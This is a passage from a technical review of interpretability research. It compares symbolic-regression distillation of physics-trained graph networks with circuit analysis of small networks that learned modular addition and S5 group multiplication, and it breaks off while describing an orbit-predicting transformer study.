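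To test whether the messages encoded forces, the team fitted each of the two or three message entries that varied most (for KL, those with the largest penalty) to a linear combination of the true force components. R² is the share of an entry's variation that the fit explains, so 1 means a perfect match. A tick marks cases where symbolic regression on the most important entry recovered the force law.

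| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
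| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

Although the bottleneck worked every time and the standard network never did, their predictions were about equally good. On springs in two dimensions, the test errors were 0.047 for the standard network, 0.046 for the bottleneck and 0.045 for L1. Accuracy alone would not have shown which network's messages resembled forces.

The standard network may still encode the force despite its near-zero values. By the linearity argument, the force could be spread over many of the 100 entries, and symbolic regression on one entry can't find it in that form.

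L1's failure on charges is harder to account for. The L1 network predicted the motion of charges in three dimensions slightly better than the bottleneck network did (errors of 0.94 and 0.99), so poor training is not the obvious cause, and the paper offers no explanation. Good prediction was therefore not enough to guarantee a correct formula. It wasn't necessary either, since symbolic regression recovered the spring law from the KL network even though that network's error on two-dimensional springs was 1.7, more than 30 times that of the other networks.

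Two of the six forces, the damped spring force and the force with a cut-off, are missing from both the R² results and the list of successes.

### What the formulas looked like

For springs in two dimensions, the L1 network's main message entry gave

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025.

Treating 1.36 and 1.37 as equal simplifies the formula to (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(r − 1)/r, plus a negligible constant. A spring with a rest length of 1 pulls with a strength proportional to r − 1, and Δx/r and Δy/r give the direction, so the formula contains both the spring law and the rest length. For the force with a cut-off, the search returned a formula with the explicit condition r > 2.

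The search can also produce a wrong formula that looks plausible. From a standard network trained on the 1/r force in three dimensions, it produced a formula that divides by r and includes m₂, but multiplies m₂ by 0.021 or 0.067 depending on whether Δz is positive. Anyone who knew the law would reject this formula, but someone who didn't might wonder whether the dependence on Δz means that space has a preferred direction.

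Whether a case is marked as recovered also depends somewhat on the search. Cranmer and colleagues list the KL network on three-dimensional springs among their failed examples, where Eureqa produced the formula 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which has no rest length. They switched to PySR for their table of successes so they could control the search settings, and there they mark the same case as recovered. They say the two programs gave equivalent results when given enough time, and they make no general claim about when recovery will succeed.

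### Energy instead of force

Cranmer and colleagues based their energy-predicting networks on the earlier Hamiltonian graph network, which summed long vectors and passed them through a further network to get the energy. They simplified it so that the total energy is the sum of one number for each particle and one for each pair. Each message is therefore a single number, and no bottleneck or penalty is needed to reduce its dimensions. The team still penalised the pair terms, because these could otherwise absorb energy that belongs to individual particles.

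Symbolic regression recovered the q₁q₂/r potential for charges and the same expression for kinetic energy in every system. Overall, the predictions were about as accurate as the L1 network's, but the error was much lower for springs in three dimensions (0.010 against 0.090) and higher for charges (3.5 against 0.94).

When Cranmer and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a reviewer asked whether they had compared this design with one that doesn't assume the total energy is a sum of particle and pair energies. The published results include only the design with that assumption, so they don't show how much the assumption contributed to the success.

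### The 2026 reproduction

Tan and colleagues repeated the force experiments with SymTorch, using four particles in two dimensions and four of the original forces. They ran symbolic regression on two message entries for each network instead of one, and added pruning as a fifth kind of training. The table shows how many of the two entries yielded the correct form of the law.

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
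| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charges | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Springs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The bottleneck result holds up. The KL results look unstable, since in two dimensions the 2020 study recovered the 1/r law and missed 1/r², while Tan and colleagues found the reverse.

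The standard network did better than before, but the scoring is lenient because a formula counts as correct if it has the right dependence on distance, mass and charge, even if it includes only one of the two directions. In the standard network trained on springs, both formulas contain Δy and neither contains Δx. They therefore describe the same component of the force, and the network must encode the other component in some of the 98 entries that nobody fitted. In the bottleneck network trained on charges, one formula contains Δx and the other Δy, so together they describe both components.

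Pruning starts with wide messages and removes entries during training. At intervals, SymTorch runs a sample of 10,240 data points through the message function, finds the entries that vary least and fixes them at zero. Pruning ends about two thirds of the way through training, so the network has time to adapt. Prediction errors stayed close to those with the bottleneck.

Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to get the benefits of a bottleneck without knowing the number of dimensions beforehand. But they also describe pruning until the message matches the dimension of the system, and SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* has users set up the schedule before training. The experiments therefore show that a network can be narrowed gradually without harm, but provide less evidence about how to find the right width when it is unknown. The 2019 paper suggested training networks of several widths and looking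 for the point at which the error changes sharply.

### Which mass is missing

The formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces again lacked m₁, the mass of the receiving particle. Tan and colleagues list this ambiguity between forces and accelerations as a limitation.

The other recovered formulas suggest that each network learned whichever quantity, force or acceleration, doesn't depend on m₁. In gravity-like systems that is the acceleration, because m₁ cancels out. For charges, one recovered message was close to q₁q₂Δx/r³, which is a force, since the acceleration would be q₁q₂Δx/(m₁r³). The spring formula, which contains no masses, is also a force. Calling every message a force, or every message an acceleration, would therefore be wrong for some of these networks.

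The R² values in the 2020 study need the same careful interpretation. The formulas extracted from its bottleneck networks for the 1/r and 1/r² forces contain m₂ but not m₁, and masses varied widely between particles. An R² of 1.000 is therefore plausible only if the "true force" in the comparison was the force divided by the receiving particle's mass, which is the form used in the 2019 paper.

### How the selection score chooses

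PySR's selection score is the drop in log loss per unit of added complexity. Tan and colleagues print a full Pareto front for one message entry of the pruned network trained on the 1/r² force, which shows how well the score works in practice. The end of that front is below, with scores calculated from the printed losses. Each formula's overall multiplier and added constant are omitted.

| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
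| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

From complexity 16 to 18 the loss roughly halves, so the score is ln(0.0260/0.0128)/2, or about 0.35. From 18 to 20 the loss barely changes, and the score is about 0.01. PySR therefore picks the formula at 18, which has the right form.

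The margin over the formula at 16 is thin, but this matters little because both formulas have the correct dependence on mass and distance and differ only in how they mix the two directions. The choice between 18 and 20 depends on the purpose. The extra 0.06 in the formula at 20 makes it a very slightly better description of this network but a worse statement of the law of gravity. The score favours the formula at 18.

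The score can favor a much less accurate formula. For the same force in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues list −142m₂Δy/r³ with an error of 160 and, further down, (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ with an error of 18. From the printed numbers, the shorter formula scores 0.44 and the longer one 0.42. Someone choosing by score alone would therefore pick the formula that leaves out Δx and has nearly nine times the error. The score measures how steeply the error falls from one formula to the next and takes no account of how much error remains, so it makes sense to read the whole list.

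### Inputs chosen by hand

The network in these experiments receives each particle's coordinates, while the symbolic regression receives more convenient variables, including the separations Δx and Δy, the distance r, and the masses and charges. Tan and colleagues even added 0.01 to r to match the simulator, which does this to avoid dividing by zero.

Supplying the distance r as an input helps the search considerably. Under the search's complexity measure, 1/r³ has a complexity of 6 if r is an available input. The search did not allow square roots, so if it had started from raw coordinates, it would have had to build the distance with a logarithm and an exponential, and the most direct expression for 1/r³ would have had a complexity of 23. The limit for a whole formula was 25, so including the mass and direction would have made the correct law too long for the search to consider.

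Choosing r as an input is reasonable, since anyone studying forces between particles would try it. But people who knew the answer had already chosen the variables, so the search's time of about ten minutes on a laptop processor is the time needed to find a law once the variables are well chosen.

### The solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from simulated particles to 31 real bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained on 30 years of positions from NASA's HORIZONS service, taken at 30-minute intervals, and kept three more years for validation. These positions come from orbit models that astronomers fit to observations using the known theory of gravity, so they are cleaner than telescope readings. They are still a harder test than the earlier simulations, because the distances and forces span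 many orders of magnitude, the data leave out smaller bodies, and the network isn't given the masses.

The team gave each body one adjustable number to serve as its mass, and divided the sum of the body's messages by that number to get its acceleration. They computed one message for each of the 465 pairs, using it for one body and its negative for the other. They fixed the Sun's number at 1 to set the scale. Randomly rotating the data during training discouraged the network from treating any direction as special.

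The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, though its simulated orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. PySR then tested more than 100 million formulas on 500 samples from the message function. Newton's law, a force proportional to M₁M₂/r² along the line between the bodies, scored highest. Both masses appear this time because messages had to come in equal and opposite pairs.

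The formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from, so it doesn't describe the network exactly. Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to hold at any scale, including for galaxies, where the network would be far outside its training data.

The inferred masses were off by 9.1% on average. The team then replaced the message function with the formula and fitted the masses again, which cut the average error to 1.6%. With these masses, the formula predicted the orbits as well as Newtonian gravity did with the correct masses. Most of the remaining error was in bodies that hardly affect the others. A planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so any network can infer it only from the planet's pull on its neighbours. This is hard for Venus, for example, which has no moon.

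### Solutions of known equations from ten data points

Tan and colleagues also distilled networks that had far more physics built in. A physics-informed network learns from data, but its training also penalizes outputs that violate a differential equation the researcher supplies. The team trained such networks on ten data points each for heat spreading along a rod, a wave on a string, and a damped oscillator. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same points, predicted much worse. The team then sampled 5,000 points from each physics-informed network and ran PySR on them.

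| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(πx)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005·e^(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

The heat and wave formulas are nearly exact, and they gave better estimates of the unknown constants than the networks did. The true heat and wave constants are 0.200 and 0.670. The networks, which fitted these constants during training, arrived at 0.196 and 0.666, while the formulas imply 0.201 and 0.670. The oscillator formula leaves out the small phase shift of 0.100 and makes up for it with a frequency that is 1.4% too low.

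Here the law is the differential equation, which the researchers wrote down before training began. For the oscillator, they also supplied the equation's constants. The distillation recovers one solution of the equation, for particular starting conditions. That can be useful when data are scarce and a solution is hard to find by hand, but it is not the same as recovering a force.

### How much of the physics was already there

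The same complaint applies in a weaker form to all the graph-network results, and it is older than graph networks. Schmidt and Lipson, whose work led to Eureqa, wrote in 2009 that their algorithm had found laws of motion "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer disputed this in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012). They proved that the published scoring rule gives every candidate formula the same score when a system has more than two variables. They then argued that the rule actually used must have been a variant with physics already built in, since it gives better scores to formulas that satisfy a consequence of Hamilton's equations or of Newton's second law.

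That criticism doesn't apply to the graph-network studies, which used Eureqa and PySR only for ordinary curve fitting. Their physical assumptions are in the architecture and the training. The design assumes that influences act between pairs, that every pair follows the same rule, and that the influences add up. Shifting all the particles together at random during training teaches the network that absolute position is irrelevant. The bottleneck supplies the number of dimensions. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's second and third laws, and say they could not have recovered the law of gravity without them.

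The data still determined much of the result. One architecture gave 1/r, 1/r², a product of charges, and a spring with its rest length, depending only on what had been simulated, so the architecture can't have contained any of those laws. It contained the general form that each law fits. But the standard network applies the same kind of shared rule to the same pairs and sums the results in the same way, and in 2020 it yielded no correct formula. Limiting the width of the message made the difference, and that width was set by someone who knew how many components a force has.

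Lemos and colleagues reply that nobody can discover a theory without some constraints. Equations of motion require concepts of space and time, and a specific force law requires a framework such as classical mechanics. They describe their method as a tool that makes parts of a scientist's work more systematic, not as a replacement for the scientist's knowledge.

This is right, but accepting it means granting most of the objection, because "discovering a law" now means "finding the unknown function inside a framework someone already trusts". That is still a common and valuable task in science. The reply is less helpful when the framework is wrong. Every force law recovered in these experiments was a sum over pairs, and none of the experiments used, for example, a force between two particles that depends on where a third one is. A graph network might still predict such a system tolerably well,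 and symbolic regression would still return its best pairwise formula. It is an open question whether anything in the output would warn the researcher, and for someone working on an unknown law it is probably the most important one.

Some later work removes individual assumptions. *Hamiltonian Graph Inference Networks* (2026) describes a method that infers from the trajectories which particles interact. Earlier designs needed the connections in advance or assumed that every particle obeys the same equation. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system for discovering the laws that Lemos and colleagues had to supply. The system works through simulated experiments with balls and springs, with noise added to the measurements, and builds up its own concepts. It arrived at Newton's second law and the conservation of energy by searching the experimental data directly, without a trained network to distil.

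## Experiments that reverse-engineer small networks trained on algorithms

Circuit analysis is most complete for small networks that have learned an exact mathematical operation. Researchers can run such a network on every possible input and inspect every weight. As with the simulated force laws, they know the right output for each input. But they don't know beforehand which algorithm the network will learn, so they have to test their account of it without a known answer to compare it with.

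### Addition modulo 113

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The sum of a and b modulo 113 is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. It had four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 neurons. The network received the numbers from 0 to 112 as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and its answer was the one with the highest logit.

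The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, which means it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, which was the first clue to the algorithm. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embedding, the table where the network looks up a vector for each number. Later layers made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

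For each frequency, the embedding places the numbers around a circle. If w = 2πk/113, the number a sits at angle wa and has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds numbers by adding their angles:

1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them using two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
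3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the results from all the frequencies to get the logit for c.

The cosine in step 3 equals 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113 and is smaller otherwise, so the right answer gets the highest total.

A smaller example, 3 + 6 modulo 7, shows the arithmetic. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and 6 has (0.623, −0.782). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.901 × 0.623) − (0.434 × −0.782) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.434 × 0.623) + (−0.901 × −0.782) = 0.97, which are the coordinates of the number 2. Steps 3 and 4 then score the candidates, with a second frequency added.

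| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when there are 113 candidates. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost one full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five of the network's frequencies have equal weight, the same wrong answer scores 1.40 and the right answer scores 5.

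### How well the evidence supports the algorithm

If the network works this way, its final step needs only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that ten such directions captured almost all of the map from neurons to logits. Along one of them, the activations were 44.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb), which is nearly a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) by the first identity in step 2.

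The ablation results were consistent with this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Keeping only the part of the neurons' activity outside the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing.

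The account is incomplete. It describes 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those with fitted formulas while leaving the other 79 unchanged raised the loss by only 3%. A weighted sum of the cosines in step 3 explains 95% of the variation in the logits. The rest looks like noise, since the network does better without it.

Knowing the circuit also helped explain grokking. During training, the team measured the network's performance using only the five frequencies, and its performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. The network first memorised the training pairs. The trigonometric circuit then formed steadily between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but the network's accuracy didn't reveal this, and its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance on unseen pairs jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what was left of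 the memorised solution.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in another network, an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can also add numbers on a circle without multiplying any coordinates. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both designs reached perfect accuracy, and the two networks the team examined most closely, one of each design, both placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock. They concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the Clock and that the one with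 fixed attention used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.14, −0.17). For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the midpoint is the point for 1, (0.62, 0.78). The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and every other answer has its own line, so the lines divide the disc like a pizza.

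The network then has to identify the line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Doubling the midpoint's angle does this, because points on opposite sides end up in the same direction. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which pairs of relu units can compute, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), the network can compute |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, which for 3 + 6 are about −0.04 and 0.20. When these are compared with each candidate's coordinates, as in step 3 of the Clock, 2 has the highest score, 0.20, and 1 is second with 0.13. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this circuit in real networks.

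The scores are low because the midpoint of 3 and 6 is close to the centre. In general, the Pizza's logit for an answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, that distance is almost zero and the answer is hard to read. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

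Two measurements are based on this difference. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. It should be close to 100% if the network adds them and lower if it multiplies them. It was 99.37% with fixed attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance is the spread in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of the spread among all pairs. A low value indicates that the logit depends on a − b, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

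The team also cut the embeddings down to a single circle, which makes the pattern clearer. The network with fixed attention then got only 32.8% of sums right, and failed at particular values of a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions and found that the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share. The comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy and 12% or fewer of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for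 later study.

### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the two algorithms are really different. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined what each group received from the attention layer. In a Clock, all input pairs with the same sum should arrive at the same point on a circle. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a disc, as expected of a Pizza, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

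This is good evidence against the claim that attention does the multiplication. But cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) can still be read from the neurons' outputs, so most of the account by Nanda and colleagues holds, with a different mechanism for step 2. A shared disc also doesn't by itself explain why the gradients of the two networks differ so much, which shows that their outputs depend on their inputs in different ways.

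McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for what the solutions share at a more abstract level. They use the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone find a number from its remainders, as their model. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number is 10, the only one on both lists.

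The theorem can't split up addition modulo 59 or 113, because both are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate groups of answers. At frequency 14 modulo 113, for example, answers 8 apart get nearly the same score, so if the right answer is c, that frequency narrows the choice to a group such as c − 8, c and c + 8. Another frequency produces a different group, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. They prove that the number of random frequencies needed for the right answer to score clearly highest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found roughly that growth in trained networks. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

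On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. This description is reasonable, but it defines "algorithm" more coarsely. Predicting which sums will fail when a circle is damaged still requires the finer description. McCracken and colleagues couldn't explain why simple networks without a trainable embedding learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful.

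*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of how the neurons combine in the simplest case, a two-layer network. Each neuron gives a noisy signal at one frequency. With enough neurons, their phases are spread evenly, so the noise cancels and the network produces the right answer by a kind of majority vote.

### What a fitted formula would leave out

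Symbolic regression on the inputs and answers of any of these perfectly accurate networks should return (a + b) mod p, provided the remainder operation is among its building blocks. This is inferred from the networks' accuracy, not from an experiment. The formula would be right for every input, but, as with the two circuits for |x|, it would be the same for a Clock, a Pizza or a network with no circles.

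The formula could even be wrong about a network that is still memorising. After 1,000 passes, the network in the grokking experiment was right on the training pairs and mostly wrong on the rest. Symbolic regression on the training pairs alone would still find (a + b) mod 113, which fits those pairs with no error. That formula is the rule behind the data, but it would misdescribe the network on most possible inputs.

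Fitting a formula to a network's logits instead of its final answers would reveal more. Zhong and colleagues in effect did this kind of symbolic distillation when they compared two formulas they had derived by hand, the Clock and the Pizza, on a network's logits, and one fit clearly better. But they define the Pizza by this output pattern and acknowledge that the circuits behind it vary, so a formula for the logits narrows down the possible mechanisms without identifying a single one.

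### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Several teams have trained small networks to combine rearrangements in S₅ and disagreed about which algorithm the networks learned.

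In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for the two combined. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case. For S₅, the network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. The comparison uses the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for abc⁻¹, which is largest when c is correct.

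Chughtai and colleagues' evidence came from a network with a single hidden layer. Two irreducible representations, meaning ones that can't be broken down into smaller ones, explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits. The sign representation is a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices, which the team recovered almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Removing the part of the activations that encoded the standard matrix for the combined element raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks trained from different random starting points learned different sets of representations, which the team took to be variations on one algorithm.

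In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. A coset is a block of the group, such as all the rearrangements that move the item in place 5 to place 1.

In one example, a neuron tests whether two rearrangements of five items, done in sequence, move the item in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first moves that item to place j, and the second moves the item in place k to place 1. Together they move the item from place 5 to place 1 only if j = k. The second rearrangement adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's sum for k = 1 to 5, and the first adds the negative of the corresponding value for j. The sum is zero exactly when j = k, so a non-zero sum rules out every answer that moves the item from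 5 to 1. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, the network can identify the answer by elimination.

A single relu neuron outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. If the explanation is right, absolute values should work better than relu. When Stander and colleagues made that replacement in 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Also as expected, reversing the sign of one of the two inputs reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm.

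Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the one-dimensional sign representation. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. For example, the number of cosets shared by the correct answer and a candidate answer correlates with the diagonal sums that Chughtai and colleagues had measured. Even the large effect of the ablation doesn't distinguish between the accounts if both depend on the same part of the activations.

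*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. The matrices of the standard representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, as the group shuffles five objects. Each neuron's weights depend on where a rearrangement sends one of these vectors, measured along a fixed direction. The weights are therefore constant on cosets and limited to a single representation. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this structure.

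Their account also explains why networks in the first study learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs only 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of its five vectors. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without running every input. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, their own explanation yielded a bound of at least 95% for 45, while the coset explanation yielded no bound above zero for any. This is only weak evidence against the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that can loosen the bound. The failures of their own explanation were more informative, because many of the networks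 without a good bound lacked part of the proposed circuit. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half the networks they trained.

They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that couldn't have been using the coset algorithm, and got qualitatively similar results. So an intervention can confirm an explanation's prediction while giving little reason to prefer that explanation over others. This is a practical example of the non-uniqueness of explanations that Méloux and colleagues proved possible in very small networks.

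A recent theorem explains part of the shared structure. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, each neuron in an idealised form of training almost surely settles on one irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. Each neuron also keeps only a one-dimensional slice of the representation's matrices, which is closer to the weights that Wu and colleagues found than to a neuron storing a whole matrix. The theorem applies to two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of using relu. These networks train on every pair, so the theorem doesn't cover grokking. It also doesn't establish that the neurons respond to cosets.

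### Circuits inside a symbolic regression model

Some symbolic regression programs are themselves neural networks. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) looked for circuits in NeSymReS, a transformer that takes a table of data points and writes a formula one symbol at a time. People can read the formula without being able to see how the network produced it.

Van Breda and Acar wanted to know which attention heads and other blocks in the part of the model that reads the data cause the model to write a given operator, such as a sine. Their method, PATCHES, samples many candidate circuits at random and replaces the activations of everything outside each one, for instance with averages. It then shifts its sampling towards small circuits that still produce the operator. The search used 100 formulas per operator, with another 400 to test whether a circuit generalised. A circuit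 counted as successful if it worked on its own, the model failed without it, and it contained no unnecessary parts. They isolated 28 circuits with this method.

The results for sine were among the clearer ones. On the test formulas where a sine was correct, the full model ranked it first 73% of the time, and a circuit of 52 components did so 79% of the time. With those components disabled, the sine never appeared among the model's top three choices. For logarithms, the full model was right 31% of the time, but one circuit of 50 components was right 66% of the time. This circuit describes the model poorly because it detects logarithms much better than the model does. The search allows such circuits because it penalises them for doing worse than a set threshold but not for doing better than the model.

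These circuits are also much less detailed than the ones for modular addition. They show which components the model needs to write "sin", but not how it recognises a sine wave in a table of numbers.

Van Breda and Acar used the circuits to check two quicker ways of judging which components matter: direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component's output directly raises a symbol's logit, and probing the component's activations for the symbol. Both mainly picked up correlations, and neither reliably identified the components the model depended on when writing the operator.

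## Both approaches applied to transformers that predict physical motion

Researchers have fitted formulas to the outputs of transformers trained on orbits and have also searched their activations for physical quantities. This work is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of symbolic distillation and circuit analysis. Unlike the graph networks that yielded force laws, these transformers have no built-in component for forces, and researchers cannot check them on every possible input, as they could with the networks that learned modular addition.

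### Accurate orbits and a test for Newton's laws

Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to other objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets affected only by the star's gravity. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, the kind of discrete symbol that language models use for pieces of text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next token.

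The transformer predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

To test whether this accuracy came from Newtonian mechanics, the team fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, on new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative position and relative velocity. The team's inductive bias probe creates many small datasets whose outputs are functions of the state, fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each, and compares the copies' predictions on new inputs. If the network tends to organise orbits by state, each copy should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states, whichever function it was trained on.

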